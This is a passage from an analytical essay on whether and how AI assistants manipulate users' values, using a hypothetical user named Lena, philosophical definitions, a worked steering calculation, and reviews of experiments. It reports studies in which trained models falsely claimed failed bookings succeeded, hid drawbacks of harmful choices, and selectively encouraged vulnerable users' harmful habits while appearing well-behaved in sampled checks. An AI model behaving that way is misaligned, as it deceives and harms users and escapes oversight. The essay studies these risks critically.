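One answer is that the operator is the manipulator. In "optimised steering", the company resembles an employer who pays sales staff on commission and never asks how they sell. It chose the target and accepted any method that met it, so it counts as the manipulator even if it doesn't know about the remarks on younger colleagues. This answer works less well when one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and neither could have foreseen the result.

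Others locate the manipulation in the optimisation itself. The assistant keeps the remarks that sell courses, whether or not they give Lena a reason. Klenk describes this pattern in people, but here there is no mind behind it. In their overview of the essays in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk report a suggestion by Jessica Pepp and colleagues that we might speak as if machines manipulate, even if they don't literally do so. They also describe the view of Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement is emergent, more like collective action than anyone's plan. Both proposals help to describe what happens to users but leave open who should answer for it. A company shouldn't escape blame because its software made the choices.

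If manipulation requires an intention and nobody had one, a system can change people's minds for the worse without manipulating them, just as a landslide can kill people without murdering them. This view seems to excuse the company in "optimised steering" too easily, but it may be right about "unaimed lean".

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, avoids the problem by asking what happened to the person influenced. On this account, a person's behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. Othello would have had the same complaint if Iago had been an android. He could complain even if his wife really had been unfaithful, because he would still have reached his true belief through Iago's mistreatment of him. If a bad dream had convinced him, his behaviour would have been tragic but not manipulated.

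On this account, technology can manipulate without having intentions, but applying it requires knowing what people are entitled to. Lena is plausibly entitled to an adviser that isn't secretly working for someone else. It's much less clear that she is entitled to one with no slant, since no human adviser could meet that standard.

### Nudges and hypernudges

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use the word "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. A school cafeteria manager might, for instance, put the salad at eye level so that pupils eat more of it. The placement works largely without the pupils' reasoning, and they may not notice it, so it could count as bypassing their reasoning or as hidden influence. It isn't pressure, and it's hard to see as trickery, since the manager isn't trying to get the pupils to make a mistake. On Klenk's definition it is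 manipulation, because the manager chose the placement for its effect.

Some accidental influence may be unavoidable, but that doesn't justify influencing people on purpose. Defenders of nudges often appeal to this unavoidability, pointing out that some item has to be displayed at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a man on a crowded subway train is bound to bump into people, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

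In 2017 the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" for nudges that use large amounts of data to adapt continually to each person's responses. The same year, Noam Scheiber reported in the *New York Times* that Uber's app told drivers who were trying to log off how close they were to an arbitrary earnings target. Uber showed the message openly, and it may well have been accurate, but Uber was using people's known preoccupation with goals to keep them driving.

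The reply that choices have to be arranged somehow is weaker for hypernudges. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, but it doesn't have to find out which foods each pupil can't resist. Adapting to each person also makes the influence harder to examine, because two users of an assistant may never see the same message, whereas pupils all see the same counter and can discuss it.

But adapting to a person isn't manipulative in itself. A good teacher also changes her approach when a pupil doesn't respond, but she is looking for an explanation the pupil will understand, while the assistant in "optimised steering" looks for whatever sells.

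### When the target is a value

Most of the examples so far concern a single choice, such as a vote or an operation. Some of the definitions are harder to apply when the target is a value. The simplest case is pressure, which produces compliance. A parent who gives in and buys the phone has not come to care about phones. A value changes only if something else happens, such as the person starting to justify her behavior to herself.

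The trickery definition is harder to apply to values than to beliefs, because it's less clear what makes a value mistaken than what makes a belief false. Someone at the company may sincerely admire ambition and think that Lena's new ranking is an improvement. By his standards, any trickery must lie in the steps that led her there, such as envy out of proportion to its cause. Anne Barnhill's version of the definition adds that the influence typically goes against the target's interests. But Lena's interests depend partly on her values, so she has lost something by her old ranking but gained by her new one.

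Changing a value slowly also allows each message to be harmless on its own. Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell a friend an enormous lie in two months. To win the friend's trust, the man spends those months giving sensible advice and making true, easily checked claims. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the man manipulated his friend all along. One could object that he had only prepared to, just as a burglar who buys a crowbar hasn't yet broken into anything. And if Gorin is right, each piece of advice was already manipulative because of the plan behind it, so this isn't quite a case in which a series of messages is manipulative but no single message is.

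Selective use of facts is a better example. Suppose twenty true considerations favour the senior post and twenty equally important ones count against it. Each evening the assistant mentions one in favour of the post, but never one against it. Every remark is true, open and mild, and a good friend might have made any of them. After twenty evenings, though, Lena has a badly distorted picture of the post, because people tend to assume that what they hear is roughly representative.

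Repetition can have a similar effect. Lena learns nothing new the fiftieth time she hears that the senior post pays more. If the remark now influences her more than it did the first time, and nothing else has changed, the added influence doesn't come from a reason.

A series of remarks can therefore have a fault that no single remark has. But if Lena's friends happened to mention only the advantages of promotion one month, they would mislead her without manipulating her, because nothing selected their remarks for their combined effect. In "optimised steering", the sales target does select the assistant's remarks for that effect. "Unaimed lean" is in between, since the slant determines which considerations come up but does not select them for their effect on Lena. Anyone checking the twenty remarks one at a time would approve them all, so to find the fault they would have to look at what the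 assistant left out.

### Why manipulation is wrong

Manipulation often harms people, but harm can't fully explain why it is wrong. Suppose a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend uses a guilt trip to stop her. She is better off, and he may have done the right thing, but it would have been better if he had found another way.

This is also a problem for the view that manipulation is wrong because it reduces autonomy, since the friend helped her carry out her own decision. A defender could say that he reduced her autonomy briefly but protected it in the long run. Sarah Buss objects more generally that manipulation leaves the victim to make her own choice. That is a reasonable point about someone manipulated into buying a phone, but it is less reassuring when the manipulator has changed the values by which she chooses.

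Others think the wrong is a kind of disrespect. Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", interested only in what they will make a person do. Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators turn people's ability to reason into a tool for someone else's ends. This view explains why manipulation can be wrong even when it fails. If Lena had ignored every remark about younger colleagues, the company would have left her autonomy intact but would still have treated her badly. But disrespect has to come from someone, so this view can't explain what is wrong with a slant that nobody intended or could have noticed.

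Sophie Gibert argues that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it violates some other right. Barnhill recommends an approach that doesn't depend on whether this is true. When people call an influence manipulative, we can ask which feature of it bothers them and whether that feature is really objectionable. In "unaimed lean", that feature would probably be Lena's reduced control over her values, whether or not anyone manipulated her.

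### The definitions applied to Lena

The table gives the most plausible verdict of each definition on whether the assistant or its company manipulates Lena.

| Manipulation as | Argument | Optimised steering | Unaimed lean | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or undermining reason | No | Yes, if the framings that work are misleading or irrelevant | Only if manipulation can be unintended | Possibly, if the framings work through envy |
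| Hidden influence | No | Yes, even if she knows there is a sales target | Yes, if unintended influence counts | No, if she understands the methods |
| Trickery | No | Only if someone at the company thinks the envy or one-sided attention is unwarranted | No, because nobody is trying to mislead her | Only if the assistant encourages feelings that its makers think unwarranted |
| Pressure | No | Only if the remarks are hard to shrug off | Probably not | Possibly, as with a strict coach |
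| Carelessness about reasons | No, if the company designed it to inform her | Yes | Only if the company neglected to check for a slant | Yes, if it uses whatever works |

The trickery account gives surprisingly weak support for calling "optimised steering" manipulative, because the company may never have considered what Lena ought to feel or attend to. The carelessness account fits that version best, since the company differs from an honest adviser in being indifferent to her reasons. However, it may also count "request" as manipulation. This is easier to accept if manipulation isn't always wrong. Lena can ask someone to influence her by methods that don't reveal reasons, as people do when they ask a friend to nag them about smoking, and a friend who agrees does not wrong her.

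## How a system learns to predict a person and to steer them

To find the remarks that sell courses in "optimised steering", the assistant needs some ability to predict how Lena will respond, but it can make such predictions without steering her.

### Predicting, acting early and steering

Suppose a friend can predict what you will order in a café. If she orders for you before you arrive, she acts on her prediction before you have decided. If she wants you to share a cake with her, and so mentions on the way that the soup was disappointing last week, she has chosen her words to influence your decision.

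Prediction alone doesn't reduce your autonomy, because you still make the choices that someone else foresees. Your friend can predict your order only because you have tastes and act on them. If you went off coffee, you would order tea and she would be wrong. Settled values also make people easier to predict. Anyone who knows Marta well could tell that she would hand in a lost wallet, and she is no less autonomous for that. Predictability that comes from a compulsion is a bad sign, but the problem is the compulsion, whether or not anyone predicts it.

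When an assistant acts before a person asks, the person can lose the moment in which they might have wanted something else. Coffee that is already on the table is easier to drink than to send back. The loss hardly matters with coffee, but it could matter if the assistant filled in Lena's shift requests each month by copying the pattern of earlier months. Even if it got them right every time, she would never spend the uncomfortable ten minutes with the rota in which she could have noticed how many rehearsals she was missing. Koralus calls the extreme form of this "autocomplete for life", in which the priorities that determine where people end up are less and less their own.

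When a system that predicts a person's decisions also chooses what she sees, it can predict what she will decide if it shows her one message instead of another. It can then make its forecast match her judgement by changing either one. Accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the system has learned about her. A food app might predict that she will order noodles, put noodles at the top of the screen and then record an order for noodles. Its success rate would rise even if it had learned nothing about her.

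### How well models predict one person

Early results with language models looked impressive. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person. On the General Social Survey, a standard questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, the model picked the person's answer 69 per cent of the time. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 81 per cent of the time, so the model was about 85 per cent as accurate as they were.

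But a model can get many answers right by giving the most common ones. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues tested whether such models capture how one person differs from another. They built a model of each participant from answers to over 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with the same people, measuring 164 outcomes. The 500 answers helped only a little. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the models scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts about each person, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The average correlation across people between the models' answers and the real ones was 0.20, against 0.145 for the demographic models.

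The best current simulations are more accurate. Park and colleagues have since revised their study, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and combining the interviews with survey answers. In one comparison, the new simulations matched people's survey answers 73 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for simulations built from demographics. People asked again two weeks later matched their own answers 80 per cent of the time. The simulations also agreed with the real person more often than with a generic simulated person, so they had captured something specific to the individual. But in economic games played for real money, none of the simulations built from prompts predicted people's choices better than guessing the average choice for everyone.

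The models succeed on the survey partly because people have already more or less given some of the answers. Park and colleagues estimate that in their interviews people state the answer to about one survey item in ten and give a basis for inferring about four in ten. Models seem to do best on questions close to what a person has already discussed. But having relevant material isn't always enough. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tried to predict personality from people's own writing, and in many configurations the models' predictions stayed close to what they would have predicted for anyone. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a test in which giving an ordinary chat model a persona to imitate did not improve its predictions of individuals.

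Models also have trouble tracking changes in a person's preferences. *HorizonBench* (2026) simulated months of conversation in which events in a user's life altered their preferences. All 25 leading models it tested chose the user's outdated preference more often than chance errors would explain. If Lena mentioned while asking for a recipe that her choir had disbanded, an assistant might well keep planning her week around rehearsals.

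This doesn't protect her much from steering, which needs less knowledge than good prediction does. A supermarket can put sweets by the till without any information about the particular child in the queue. An assistant could use whatever influences people on average, or try many things on Lena and keep the few that work. Changing her into someone predictable might even be easier than learning to predict her as she is.

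### The loop

A personalised assistant can learn from its user in a repeating cycle that begins with a record of her. People rarely tell a chatbot who they are, as *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) points out, but their background and values show through when they ask it to write an email or translate a text. A program can build a detailed profile from a modest amount of text. The one in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) reads at most four of a person's messages from each of up to 100 recent ChatGPT conversations, and infers their personality, values, routines, relationships and goals. Some of these inferences may be wrong, but the assistant can still act on them.

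The system then combines the record with the user's latest message to produce a reply. One set-up in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) instructs the model to extract the user's key personality traits from memory and use them in its response. The paper reports that context from earlier interactions often makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

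The user may then rate or correct the reply, but she also gives feedback without meaning to. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) lists engagement, edits and the flow of the conversation as signals a system can learn from.

The system can then change its record of Lena, which affects only her, or its developers can train the underlying model on reactions from many users. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses both user records and reactions. It derives a short description of how each user likes the assistant to respond, and it rewrites unsatisfactory replies based on what the user said next.

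After the update the cycle starts again, but Lena may have changed slightly in the meantime. Gârbacea thinks the main challenge for continuous learning is to distinguish stable signals from passing noise. The system may also have caused the change itself, in which case it will record its own effect on Lena as a fact about her.

The same cycle can also benefit the user. *Value Faces* (2026) describes a tool that infers values from people's past messages so that they can inspect how they present themselves in different relationships. In "request", Lena might want the assistant to remember what encourages her. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes customisation, which the user sets, from changes that the system initiates. Lena's request begins as customisation, but she makes it once, while the assistant collects new reactions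 every day. If it learns mainly from those reactions, her instruction will gradually have less effect.

Whether the loop adapts to Lena or steers her depends largely on how the system scores its outputs and how far into the future it counts their effects.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) analyzed the long-term version of this problem for systems that choose posts, articles and videos for people using reinforcement learning. Such a system tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns to prefer the actions that bring the most reward over time. A number called the discount factor sets how much later rewards count.

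Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has the same data on both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Clicks therefore depend on interests that the system doesn't observe. What people read can also change those interests.

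A recommended article can produce clicks in two ways. A person may like it and click on it, or it may change her interests so that she clicks on more articles later. The reward counts both kinds of click equally. If the system can get more reward by changing her interests, it may learn to do so. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering.

They add that a system may never learn this even when it could. A system actually exploits user tampering if it behaves differently from how it would have behaved after the same training in a world where recommendations did not affect users' later preferences. This comparison separates two versions of Lena's case that are otherwise hard to tell apart. In "unaimed lean", the assistant would have the same slant in that world, because the slant came from elsewhere in its training. In "optimised steering", it would not make the remarks that were rewarded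 only because they made her more ambitious, though it would still make any that sold a course on the spot.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a simulation in which a recommender suggested 30 articles in a row to a user, choosing each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Showing partisan users content from the other side made them more likely to click on content from their own side later, and the system learned to exploit this. With a left-wing user, it first tested what the user liked, then recommended mostly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and mostly gave centrists what they already liked, since it could not change them.

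The result shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can discover and use this polarisation effect, but not that real people would respond in the same way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulated users. The system also gained little from tampering. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the time, then stuck with the most successful source, earned about as much. Yet training repeatedly produced tampering. A company might therefore lose little by preventing it, but can't rule out a strategy just because its benefit is small.

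One proposed fix is to reward the system for recommendations that would have suited the user's original interests. But the system would then keep showing very little politics to someone who later took it up for her own reasons. A better fix requires deciding which of her changing values to use when scoring recommendations, a problem Micah Carroll and colleagues have studied.

### Lena's 300 conversations

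A calculation shows how much the time horizon matters. Suppose the weights Lena gives to everything she cares about add up to 1, and promotion starts at 0.30. She has 300 conversations with the assistant, about one a day for ten months. The more she cares about promotion, the more courses she buys, so in each conversation the operator earns an amount equal to promotion's current weight.

The assistant can add a steering message to any conversation. The operator immediately loses 0.05, perhaps because the message makes the answer less useful, and the message raises Lena's weight on promotion by 0.001 in every later conversation.

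A system that counts only the present conversation never steers, since it would lose 0.05 and gain nothing. Lena's weight stays at 0.30 and the operator earns 300 × 0.30 = 90.

A system that counts all 300 conversations also includes the later gain from each message. A message in conversation *t* adds 0.001 in each of the remaining 300 − *t* conversations, for a total of 0.001 × (300 − *t*), which is more than 0.05 whenever more than 50 conversations remain.

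| Message in conversation | Later conversations affected | Later earnings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 0.299 | 0.249 |
| 150 | 150 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 249 | 51 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| 250 | 50 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 299 | 1 | 0.001 | −0.049 |

The system therefore steers in the first 249 conversations and then stops. Lena's weight on promotion ends at 0.549, so promotion matters more to her than everything else combined. The messages bring in about 43.6 and cost about 12.5, which raises the operator's total from 90 to about 121. The system made Lena more ambitious even though the operator had asked it only for earnings.

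The result is very sensitive to how much weight the system gives to future conversations. With a discount factor of 0.98, meaning that each conversation counts 2 per cent less than the one before, the later gains from steering never make up for the loss, so the system never steers. With a factor of 0.99, it steers in the first 230 conversations.

The long horizon could also come from the company, which might test two versions of the assistant, one of which happens to steer in every conversation. After 100 conversations the steering version has earned 29.95 and the other 30, so a three-month test gives no reason to prefer steering. In a ten-month test, the steering version would have earned much more. If the company kept whichever version earned more over the longer test, it would be selecting for steering, even if neither version had learned to optimize for anything beyond the current conversation.

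The example assumes that each message has a permanent effect. If the effect faded by 2 per cent from one conversation to the next, the operator would never quite recover the cost of any message. The example also assumes that Lena keeps using the assistant. If each steering message had even a 0.3 per cent chance of making her leave for good, steering would never be profitable, because the operator would risk losing all its future earnings from her. But if worrying about her career made her consult the assistant more often, steering would be even more profitable.

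The operator's income also has to depend on Lena's ambition. A company that charged a flat subscription would gain nothing directly from making her care more about promotion, though it would still want her to stay subscribed. Each message also has to influence her as much as the last. If Lena became harder to influence as she gave promotion more weight, the system would stop sooner.

Finally, the system has to find out whether the messages work. A change of 0.001 is much too small to detect in one person's behaviour, so the system would need data from many users or some general knowledge of what persuades people. The real effect may be even smaller. Koralus notes that researchers find it hard to establish reliable framing effects, and that some have found no evidence for nudges after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Experiments are needed to find out whether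 conversations with AI systems can move people's values this far.

### Training on users' reactions

Chatbots can learn to exploit users' reactions over much shorter periods. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

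In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket but got an error the user couldn't see. It learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the user by asking, for example, whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time. The assistant learned to leave out the drawbacks, because users who went ahead rated it higher later in the conversation. The second case comes closest to steering, since the assistant gained by changing the user's decision.

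Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users exploitable. These users were gullible or too dependent on a chatbot therapist, and they gave good ratings to replies that encouraged their harmful habits. Even when they made up 2 per cent of users, the model learned to identify them and encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily conclude that its assistant was behaving well.

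The experiment used simulated users whose ratings were exploitable by design, and most of the manipulation took advantage of weaknesses these users already had. The conversations lasted only one or two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. So they showed that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, but not that it can learn to change someone's values gradually for a later reward.

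Common training methods give a model little reason to steer people. According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), current reinforcement learning for language models uses only people's immediate preferences. *Position* (2026), which argues that language models should serve users' well-being, similarly finds that training favours whatever seems most supportive in the moment, and that companies' goals for keeping users strengthen this tendency. In the numerical example, a system trained this way would be the one that never steers. Its constant agreement might still change Lena over time, but the system would get no extra reward for the change.

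That may not last, because researchers are developing assistants that learn over longer periods. *PEARL* (2026) trains a calendar assistant over many rounds, rewarding it at first for collecting evidence about the user's preferences and later for acting on those preferences. This target is much safer than course sales because the assistant does well by fitting the user's preferences, and would gain from changing them only if the new ones were easier to satisfy.

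*Long-term Measurements* proposes that training take account of how users change, so that systems avoid harms such as weakening users' skills. This could prevent some harms that current methods ignore, but rewarding systems for long-term outcomes would also give them an incentive to steer users. An assistant rewarded for Lena's well-being over ten months, as measured by a questionnaire, could earn more reward by steering her towards whatever values led her to give higher-scoring answers.

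## What experiments and usage records show about changed judgements

The calculation about Lena's 300 conversations was based on the assumption that each steering message moves her values a little and that the movement lasts. Researchers have begun to test parts of this assumption on real people, but they have mostly measured judgements, attitudes and feelings, which are easier to measure than values, and have rarely followed anyone for more than a few weeks.

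### Moral ratings after five minutes of conversation

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tried to shift the moral judgements of 53 young adults in Hong Kong. The participants rated eight cases of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each case, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the case again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating. In the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight cases again.

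The researchers told the persuading chatbot to act as a neutral "ethics dialogue coach" and never reveal which way it was pushing. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot raised mitigating considerations, such as the pressure someone was under or whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it raised considerations such as foreseeable harm and the duties of the person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random.

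The average ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed:

| Conversation | First rating | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The shift was still there at the end of the two weeks, but it is unclear whether it had grown. Teng and colleagues describe it as growing stronger because their standardised effect sizes were larger at the end, but the later ratings didn't differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

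Even this is less certain than it looks, because the chatbot always argued against the participant's first rating, and an unusually high or low rating tends to move back toward the person's usual view anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose a participant's settled view of the manager is about 6, but her answers vary by a point or two with her mood. If she happens to say 8 the first time, she will probably say something lower the next time, whatever anyone tells her in between.

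The unrelated chats don't solve the problem in the main comparison because their average combines high and low ratings, so any upward and downward corrections largely cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore also compared the persuaded ratings with ratings from unrelated chats that had started on the same side of the midpoint. Just after the conversation, only the persuaded ratings had changed significantly. This is reasonable evidence of an immediate effect, although the comparison for leniency only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045).

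By the follow-up two weeks later, however, the high ratings from the unrelated-chat rounds had also fallen, while the persuaded ratings had stayed roughly the same. Teng and colleagues conclude that persuasion lasted and that regression doesn't explain it, but the gap between the two sets of ratings had shrunk. A better check would compare the total change from the first rating to the last in persuaded and unpersuaded cases that started equally high. Their check compares only the two halves of that period separately, so the evidence for an immediate shift is stronger than the evidence for a lasting one.

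It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the chatbot's one-sidedness. Participants who spent five minutes talking about cats and dogs had little reason to reconsider their judgement of the manager. Even a fair discussion of the case might have softened some harsh first ratings, as happened to Lena's priorities in "argument". Adding a third group that discussed the cases with an even-handed chatbot would have separated the effect of steering from the effect of reconsidering.

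Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but people can notice that someone is arguing with them and still like that person. Asking participants directly what the chatbot was trying to do would have been more informative.

People's ratings of a particular case can also change without a change in their values. If they decide that a teacher who hit a sleeping pupil's hand must have been under great strain, they may judge the teacher less harshly but care about children as much as before. People in a pilot study reported only moderate confidence in their ratings of these cases, so the ratings may have been much easier to change than settled convictions.

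Teng and colleagues also asked how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved, a judgement that should have changed if the underlying value had. These ratings shifted modestly after the conversations, but two weeks later there was no significant overall difference between the persuasion and unrelated-chat cases. However, people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness wanted harsher punishment at the follow-up than they had at the start. Teng and colleagues reply that they had told the chatbot to target only the immorality ratings, and that punishment is a distinct kind of judgement. Still, someone who had really become more relaxed about favouritism would probably want less punishment for it.

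### Writing with a slanted assistant

People can see that a chatbot is discussing their opinions with them, but a writing assistant that suggests the next few words is easier to mistake for a mere convenience.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and shifted their answers to a later survey about social media.

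*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two further preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the position the AI suggestions favoured.

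Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. This supports the suspicion that a notice about the sales target would do little to protect Lena.

The suggestions also changed opinions more than pre-written arguments did. If the suggestions contained no better reasons than the arguments, then some of their influence came from something other than reasons. The researchers explain that people who accept a suggestion write the biased view themselves, and that expressing a view can change what a person thinks. The same could happen to Lena if she asked her assistant to draft a message to the choir. She might send "I need to put my career first for a while" because it sounds polite and saves time, but she would also be telling thirty people what her priorities are.

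Neither set of experiments shows that a value changed. Someone can come to support letting felons vote after reading a new argument about rehabilitation, without caring more or less about mercy. A survey taken after a writing task is also weak evidence of how the person will think months later.

### Biases that people keep

Older experiments suggest that people can adopt an AI's bias and keep it after they stop using the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), participants classified images of tissue samples in a simulated medical task. A fictitious AI gave them recommendations with noticeable, systematic errors. When participants later did the task without help, they made the same kind of error.

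*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes a similar effect on how people read faces. Participants saw arrays of 12 faces and judged whether each array looked more sad or more happy overall. After some practice, they showed almost no bias. They then did 300 rounds in which they answered, saw a biased AI's answer, and could change their own. They changed their answer in about 33 per cent of rounds when the AI disagreed, but in only 0.3 per cent when it agreed. Interacting with the AI made their own judgements more biased.

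An AI's slant can also counteract a bias that people already have. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, participants chose character traits for men and women, first alone and then with recommendations from an AI. Recommendations that fitted gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, while recommendations that challenged the stereotypes reversed the pattern. In one of the experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote short character descriptions to explain the recommendations, and the results were much the same as without them.

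These experiments are closer to "unaimed lean" than to "optimised steering", because the AI didn't adapt to each person. They suggest that a constant slant can affect people even without arguments. But the participants were new to judging tissue samples, whereas Lena has spent years deciding between work and her choir. She can also compare the assistant's view with what happens when she misses a rehearsal, while someone looking at an unfamiliar image may have only the AI's answer to rely on.

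### How persuasive AI systems are

Current AI systems can be very persuasive when persuasion is the goal. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI systems persuaded people better than champion debaters did and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Teng and colleagues cite earlier work in which conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. They also cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about the people it was talking to.

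A donation is better evidence than a survey answer, because people give up something to make it. But a donation doesn't necessarily involve a change of values. Someone who already cares about sick children may donate because the AI told her about a hospital she had never heard of.

These results matter for Lena mainly because they show how persuasive her assistant could be. If it out-argues professionals, it will probably out-argue Marta, who has only a few minutes on the phone to persuade Lena to come to rehearsal. The results don't show whether many small acts of persuasion, each about a particular shift or evening, would change how Lena ranks her family, choir and career.

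### Weeks of daily use

Longer experiments have mostly measured loneliness and dependence. Neither is a change of values, but both could make one more likely or harder to reverse. If Lena came to depend on her assistant, she would find it harder to stop using it, and if she saw less of her friends, fewer people would notice that she had changed.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and asked them to talk about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

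The first version of the paper reported some differences between these groups, such as slightly less loneliness among people using voice. However, those estimates adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot. People with a voice version also talked for longer, so the adjustment could distort a comparison that random assignment had made fair. A revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

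People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, saw less of other people, and showed more dependence and compulsive use. The analysis allowed for how lonely and sociable people were at the start, but something else could still have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. For example, someone who breaks up with a partner in the second week may feel lonelier and also turn to ChatGPT more often. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and the average participant used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

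Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Chatting had no significant overall effect on people's social health, loneliness or relationships. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it affected their social lives more, for better or worse, but this was their own impression.

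Research on chatbots and loneliness has given mixed results. In a two-week trial with 296 new university students, only those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Talking to a supportive AI "friend" worked no better than writing one sentence a day in a journal. A four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults found that conversations with a chatbot may leave people lonelier, as Osmonbekov reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). The results don't necessarily conflict, because a trial of that size can detect effects that a trial with a few hundred people would miss.

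A study from the same laboratory as the student trial surveyed more than 2,000 people once a quarter for a year, a longer period than Lena's ten months. People who used chatbots more also tended to be lonelier, 404 Media reports. But this is a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to use chatbots more.

Chatbot use may increase attachment to AI faster than it increases loneliness. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) asked 89 people to discuss emotional and social matters with a commercial chatbot for ten minutes a day over five weeks, while 60 others used AI as usual. Feelings of attachment to AI rose by about 33 percentage points in the first group. Some of this rise is unsurprising because one suggested activity was trying to build a friendship or deep emotional relationship with the chatbot. The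 first group also answered questions about their assigned chatbot, while the others answered about AI in general.

At the end, Chandra and colleagues asked participants whether they relied on AI for decisions about important parts of their lives, and whether AI had given them a "negative self-perception and loss of autonomy". Asking about autonomy was useful, but the second item is hard to answer because a person might have lost some autonomy and still feel good about herself. In "optimised steering", Lena could sincerely deny both parts, because she is pleased with her ambition and doesn't know where it came from.

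Experiments on social media feeds are also inconclusive. Around the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of one ranked by an algorithm. Over three months, this changed what people saw and reduced their time on the platforms, but didn't significantly change their political polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved posts expressing hostility towards political opponents up or down people's X feeds for ten days, and this shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The earlier result doesn't rule out an influence from feeds, because switching off an algorithm may not undo the effects of years of use.

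### A week of conversations with Claude

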